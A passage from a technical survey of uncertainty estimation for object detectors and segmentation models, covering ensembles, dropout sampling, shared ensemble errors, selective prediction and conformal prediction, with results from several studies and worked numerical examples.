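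*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) deliberately makes a selected subset of an image classifier's predictions underconfident to address confident errors. This results in a higher average calibration error than ordinary isotonic regression would give. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the selected predictions are wrong, and on how much harm a confident error does compared with low confidence in a correct prediction.

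## Ensembles, dropout and conformal prediction

Recalibration that uses only the score can't separate a pedestrian from a shadow with the same score. Several models, or several runs of one model, might separate them if their predictions agree on the pedestrian and differ on the shadow. Conformal prediction instead uses errors on held-out images to enlarge a detector's output until it contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

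### Ambiguous images and missing training data

A detector can be uncertain for two reasons. The image may not hold enough information, as when a distant shape in fog could be a person or a post. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The detector may also have been trained on too few examples of something, such as people in wheelchairs, which is called epistemic uncertainty. More training data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

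A single score mixes the two. Suppose five models score the same box for "person", and the average is 0.60 in both of these cases:

| Scores from five models | Total uncertainty | Average within each model | Due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

The uncertainty of a score p is its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average score. Subtracting the average entropy of their individual scores leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the models. An ambiguous image would produce scores like those in the first row. In the second row, models trained on the same data give opposite answers, which suggests that the data were not enough to determine the answer.

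*Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (Rey, Mnih and colleagues, 2025) measured only overall uncertainty, because earlier work had found the two kinds difficult to tell apart in practice.

### Matching boxes from different runs

An ensemble is several networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Dropout uses one trained network and switches off a random part of it on each run. Test-time augmentation runs one network on flipped or resized copies of the image.

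Combining the results is easy in semantic segmentation because every run scores the same pixels, so the software can average the scores. Detectors return a different list of boxes each time, so the software first has to match the boxes, usually by grouping those that overlap closely. It then averages the scores and positions in each group. It also needs a rule for models that miss an object. Suppose three of five detectors find an object, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Averaging over those three gives 0.80. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* counts each missing box as a score of 0, which gives 0.48 and prevents a high score for an object that only a few models detect.

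Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, were the first to use dropout this way in object detection. They ran SSD, an early single-stage detector, on 30,000 computer-generated indoor images that contained many unknown objects. They grouped boxes with an IoU of at least 0.95 and rejected groups whose averaged scores had high entropy. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better:

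| Version | F1 | False reports on unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no filter | 0.220 | 18,331 |
| One run, entropy filter | 0.227 | 12,638 |
| 10 dropout runs, filter set to give the first row's F1 | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| 42 dropout runs, filter set for the best F1 | 0.309 | 32,034 |

Dropout more than halved the false reports at equal F1, but filtering a single run by entropy achieved over half of that reduction with almost no extra computation. The last row shows that dropout can also produce far more false reports if the threshold is set to find more known objects. Some of the increase may come from counting the same object more than once, since the strict overlap rule often left several groups on one object.

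A year later, Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, compared ways of grouping the boxes from 20 runs. The best rule required an IoU of 0.95 and the same label. They measured the average of two rates, the share of correct detections rejected and the share of wrong ones accepted, at the best threshold:

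| Source of the wrong detections | One run | 20 dropout runs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of known objects | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Everyday photographs of unknown objects | 23.5% | 17.8% |
| Underwater photographs | 16.2% | 9.9% |

Dropout helped most with underwater scenes, which look nothing like the training photographs, and hardly at all with ordinary mistakes on known objects. The spread of the boxes within a group was also an imperfect measure of how accurately they were placed, because some badly placed boxes varied little from run to run.

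### Recent comparisons in segmentation

Newer studies find no method that helps everywhere. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tested 39 configurations of the segmentation model Mask2Former on real and simulated street scenes, with three image networks. One configuration was a single ordinary run. The others used dropout, test-time augmentation, earlier video frames or combinations of these, with up to 20 predictions per image. The tests covered semantic segmentation and panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects.

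Compared with the single run, the results ranged from about 100% worse to about 75% better, depending on the task, the images and the network. Combining methods helped most with calibration in semantic segmentation. The single run was often best at finding badly segmented images in the panoptic task, even though the comparison favoured the sampling methods. Smith and Ferrie reported the best uncertainty measure for each configuration, choosing from 11 measures for the sampling methods and six for the single run.

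Earlier video frames seemed very good at revealing unknown objects, but Smith and Ferrie attribute much of this to how the test was set up. The unknown objects appeared only in the current frame, so the earlier frames were bound to differ from it. The study did not include ensembles of separately trained networks.

Rey and colleagues tested such ensembles on satellite images of French crops and of forests worldwide. Five models together segmented the images better than one. For the best architecture, average IoU rose from 64.8% to 66.2% on crops and from 66.0% to 68.5% on forests. But the ensembles were no better than a single model at identifying their own wrong pixels. The variance between the five models was a poor indicator of errors, and the simplest measure, 1 minus the highest class score, worked best. On the crop images, the architecture mattered far more than whether one model or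 five were used.

One possible explanation is that averaging corrects the pixels that only one or two models get wrong. The remaining errors are then more often shared by the models, and disagreement can't reveal shared errors.

*RADMI* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for ensembles. Their pixel uncertainty had a correlation of 0.715 with actual errors, compared with 0.493 for the entropy of a single model's scores and 0.467 for 20 dropout runs. The two results are compatible if those errors were a single model's, because an ensemble could be uncertain about pixels that the single model got wrong but the ensemble got right.

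### When the models agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement between the models in an ensemble can reveal an error, but not if they all make the same one. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering simulations, notes that highly correlated ensemble members produce a narrow range of predictions even when their shared answer is inaccurate. Detectors trained on the same photographs are likely to have this problem. If none of the photographs show sharks, five networks may all learn that a grey shape with a tail fin is an aeroplane, and so mislabel a shark in the same way.

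A small amount of shared error can remove most of the benefit of using an ensemble. Suppose each of five models is wrong on 10% of images. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on only one image in 100,000, so a unanimous answer is almost certainly right. Suppose instead that a misleading feature causes all five to make the same mistake on 5% of images, and their other errors are independent. The models then agree on about 77.5% of images, including the 5% where they share the mistake, so a unanimous answer is wrong about 6.5% of the time. That is not much better than the 10% error rate of a single model.

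*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that compares every pair of models on every image and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. In its example, five models classify three images, which makes 30 comparisons. The two models give the same wrong answer in 12 of them, which a check for disagreement would miss, and different wrong answers in 7, which it would flag.

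Training an ensemble's members on different data, or giving them different architectures, might make their errors less alike. But the photographs selected because EfficientDet-D7 made confident errors on them were also hard for detectors with other architectures, so changing the architecture alone is unlikely to remove all shared errors.

### Withholding the most uncertain outputs

An uncertainty estimate is useful if it identifies outputs that a system should withhold, for example by passing them to a person. This is called selective prediction. The software ranks all outputs by uncertainty, keeps the least uncertain share c, and calculates

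error at share c = wrong outputs kept / all outputs kept.

Plotting this error for every value of c gives a risk-coverage curve. Suppose a model labels 1,000 pixels and gets 50 wrong. Forty of the errors are among the 200 most uncertain pixels, and the other ten are confident errors:

| Share kept | Pixels kept | Wrong pixels kept | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 80% | 800 | 10 | 1.25% |
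| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Withholding a fifth of the pixels removes most of the errors. But if the ten confident errors are among the 100 least uncertain pixels, withholding more pixels makes the remaining output worse.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kujur, 2026) used this curve to evaluate the segmentation of white blood cells in 80 test images. A second network corrected the first one's output near uncertain cell edges. The average error along the curve fell from 0.0009 to 0.0007, but the calibration error rose from 0.0079 to 0.0106. Both can happen at once because the curve depends on the order of the uncertainties and the number of mistakes, not on the values of the scores. The improvement is small compared with the variation between images. Some errors remained because the first network was confident in them, so the second network was not directed to correct them.

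Rey and colleagues' version of this test also counts the correct pixels lost, and ensembles did best on it. A single network that adds random noise to its logits, with the noise correlated between pixels, came second. Compared with an ordinary network, it had about 1% more parameters, while an ensemble of five had five times as many.

A system that withholds an uncertain output must still account for the object it may have detected. If a car's software discards an uncertain detection of a pedestrian and has no fallback, it misses the pedestrian.

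### A margin that covers 90% of true boxes

Split conformal prediction turns held-out errors into a guarantee about new outputs. It works with any trained detector. To enlarge boxes so that they contain at least 90% of the true ones, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 held-out objects that the detector found. For each, record the smallest margin that would make the predicted box contain the whole true box if added to all four sides.
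2. Sort the 99 margins from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 12 pixels.
3. Add 12 pixels to every side of each new box.

With n held-out objects, the position in the list is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. If the new object and the held-out ones are exchangeable, the margin needed for the new object has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the held-out margin at that position. PLUM's bound on false alarms relies on the same assumption.

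The guarantee can require boxes much larger than the objects, especially when the objects are small. Adding a 12-pixel margin on each side of a perfectly predicted box lowers the IoU to 0.69 for a pedestrian of 80 by 200 pixels and to 0.05 for a distant person of 4 by 12 pixels.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, therefore compared fixed margins with margins that grow with the detector's own estimate of its position error. They used three collections of driving scenes and averaged the results over 100 random divisions into held-out and test data:

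| Images | Fixed: true boxes covered | Fixed: IoU | Scaled: true boxes covered | Scaled: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 0.75 | 72% | 0.80 |
| BDD100K | 74% | 0.43 | 72% | 0.46 |
| CODA | 72% | 0.45 | 70% | 0.51 |

Scaled margins fitted the objects more tightly and covered slightly fewer of them. Coverage is below 90% in every row because Ries and colleagues set the 90% target for each side separately. Each of the four sides may fail 10% of the time, so the guarantee for the whole box is 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60%. A 90% guarantee for the box would need a 97.5% target for each side, and so wider margins.

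*TriCCOT* (2026), a detector for objects in space, also fits the correction for each side of the box separately, so the correction can shift a box that is consistently off to one side. The enlarged box then goes to a second network, which needs the whole object in the box to classify it.

### What the 90% applies to

The 90% is an average over new objects and over the choice of held-out objects, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of image. If 90% of the objects a car encounters appear by day and 10% at night, covering 94.4% of the daytime objects and only 50% of the night-time ones gives 90% overall. Fitting separate margins for day and night would help if there are enough held-out objects for each.

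The held-out images must also resemble the images the detector processes in use, though neither set has to resemble the training images. A company could therefore keep an existing detector and refit only the margin for a new city. Ries and colleagues took a detector trained on BDD100K and tested it on CODA, but they apparently fitted the margins on CODA as well, so their results don't show how far coverage falls when fog or a new camera makes the held-out images unrepresentative.

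Average coverage also doesn't guarantee that any one enlarged box contains the true box, and the method doesn't identify the 10% that fail. The guarantee in the example applies only to objects that the detector found. If the detector draws a "person" box around a shadow, the method enlarges that box too, although there is no person there.

### Missed objects, labels and masks

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extend the guarantee to more of the detector's output. Their method first sets the operating threshold, then a margin for the boxes and a set of possible labels for each object. It builds on conformal risk control, which limits an average loss, such as the share of objects missed in each image. For n held-out images and a loss between 0 and 1, it chooses the smallest adjustment for which

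(total loss on held-out images + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new image. With 999 held-out images and a target of 10%, the total loss can be at most 99, so the threshold has to be low enough that the average share missed is no more than 9.9%. This limit does not cover false alarms, and lowering the threshold to meet it will usually add some. Andéol and colleagues cite earlier medical work that limits missed objects and false alarms together.

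Label sets work in a similar way. Instead of "car", the output might be "car or truck", with a guarantee that the set contains the right label 99% of the time. In Ries and colleagues' test on KITTI, the sets had 1.8 labels on average. The detector's single best label was already right more than 99% of the time, so the labels added to meet the guarantee were seldom needed. A set of known classes also can't contain the right label for an object of an unknown class.

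Ries and colleagues suggest guaranteeing how much of an object's area its mask covers. An engineer could lower the pixel threshold until the masks of held-out objects contained, on average, slightly more than 90% of the true pixels. The mask would grow most where pixel scores fall gradually. If a model confidently labels part of a tumour as healthy, the threshold may have to fall so far that the mask also includes much healthy tissue.

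### A guarantee for pixel scores

Conformal methods enlarge an output but leave its scores uncorrected. In *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, Viti and Holler (2026) correct the scores and bound their remaining calibration error. Their method sorts pixels into bins by score, with about the same number in each, and replaces every score in a bin with the share of held-out pixels there that belong to the object. This is a form of ordinary recalibration. Their contribution is the bound on how far the replacement can be from the true share.

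Neighbouring pixels usually have the same label, so a set of images contains fewer independent cases than pixels. Fifty held-out images of 256 by 256 pixels contain about 3.3 million pixels, or 330,000 in each of ten equal bins. If the pixels were independent, the standard error of a share near 50% would be about 0.1 percentage points. If the labels came in blocks of 1,000 identical pixels, each bin would have only about 330 independent cases, and the standard error would be 2.8 points. Viti and Holler estimate how the dependence between pixels weakens with distance and use it to widen the bound. They report useful bounds with as few as 50 held-out images.

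The guarantee has two versions. The weaker one limits the chance that a pixel's new score is off by more than a chosen amount, averaged over scores. The stronger one requires every score to be within that amount at once, so a large error among the few pixels scored near 0.9 counts even if it barely changes the average.

Viti and Holler compared their method with six others on nine image collections, including skin lesions, street scenes and pets. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling did about as well on most collections by the weaker standard, but by the stronger one, only the new method kept the largest error below 0.1 with a probability above 90%. However, they used only five random divisions of the data, and each either passes or fails the stronger standard, so "above 90%" on a collection means that all five passed.

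The bound is also weaker than a strict guarantee. It depends on a trained network's estimate of how strongly the pixels influence each other, and it applies only to models that separate one kind of object from the background. The proof also assumes that once a pixel's own score bin is known, other pixels' bins provide no information about its label. This is doubtful at the edge of a lesion, where a pixel scored 0.7 is probably more likely to be lesion if its neighbours score 0.99 than if they score 0.1. Viti and Holler acknowledge that the assumption may be too strong and leave open whether a similar bound is possible for particular regions of an image.
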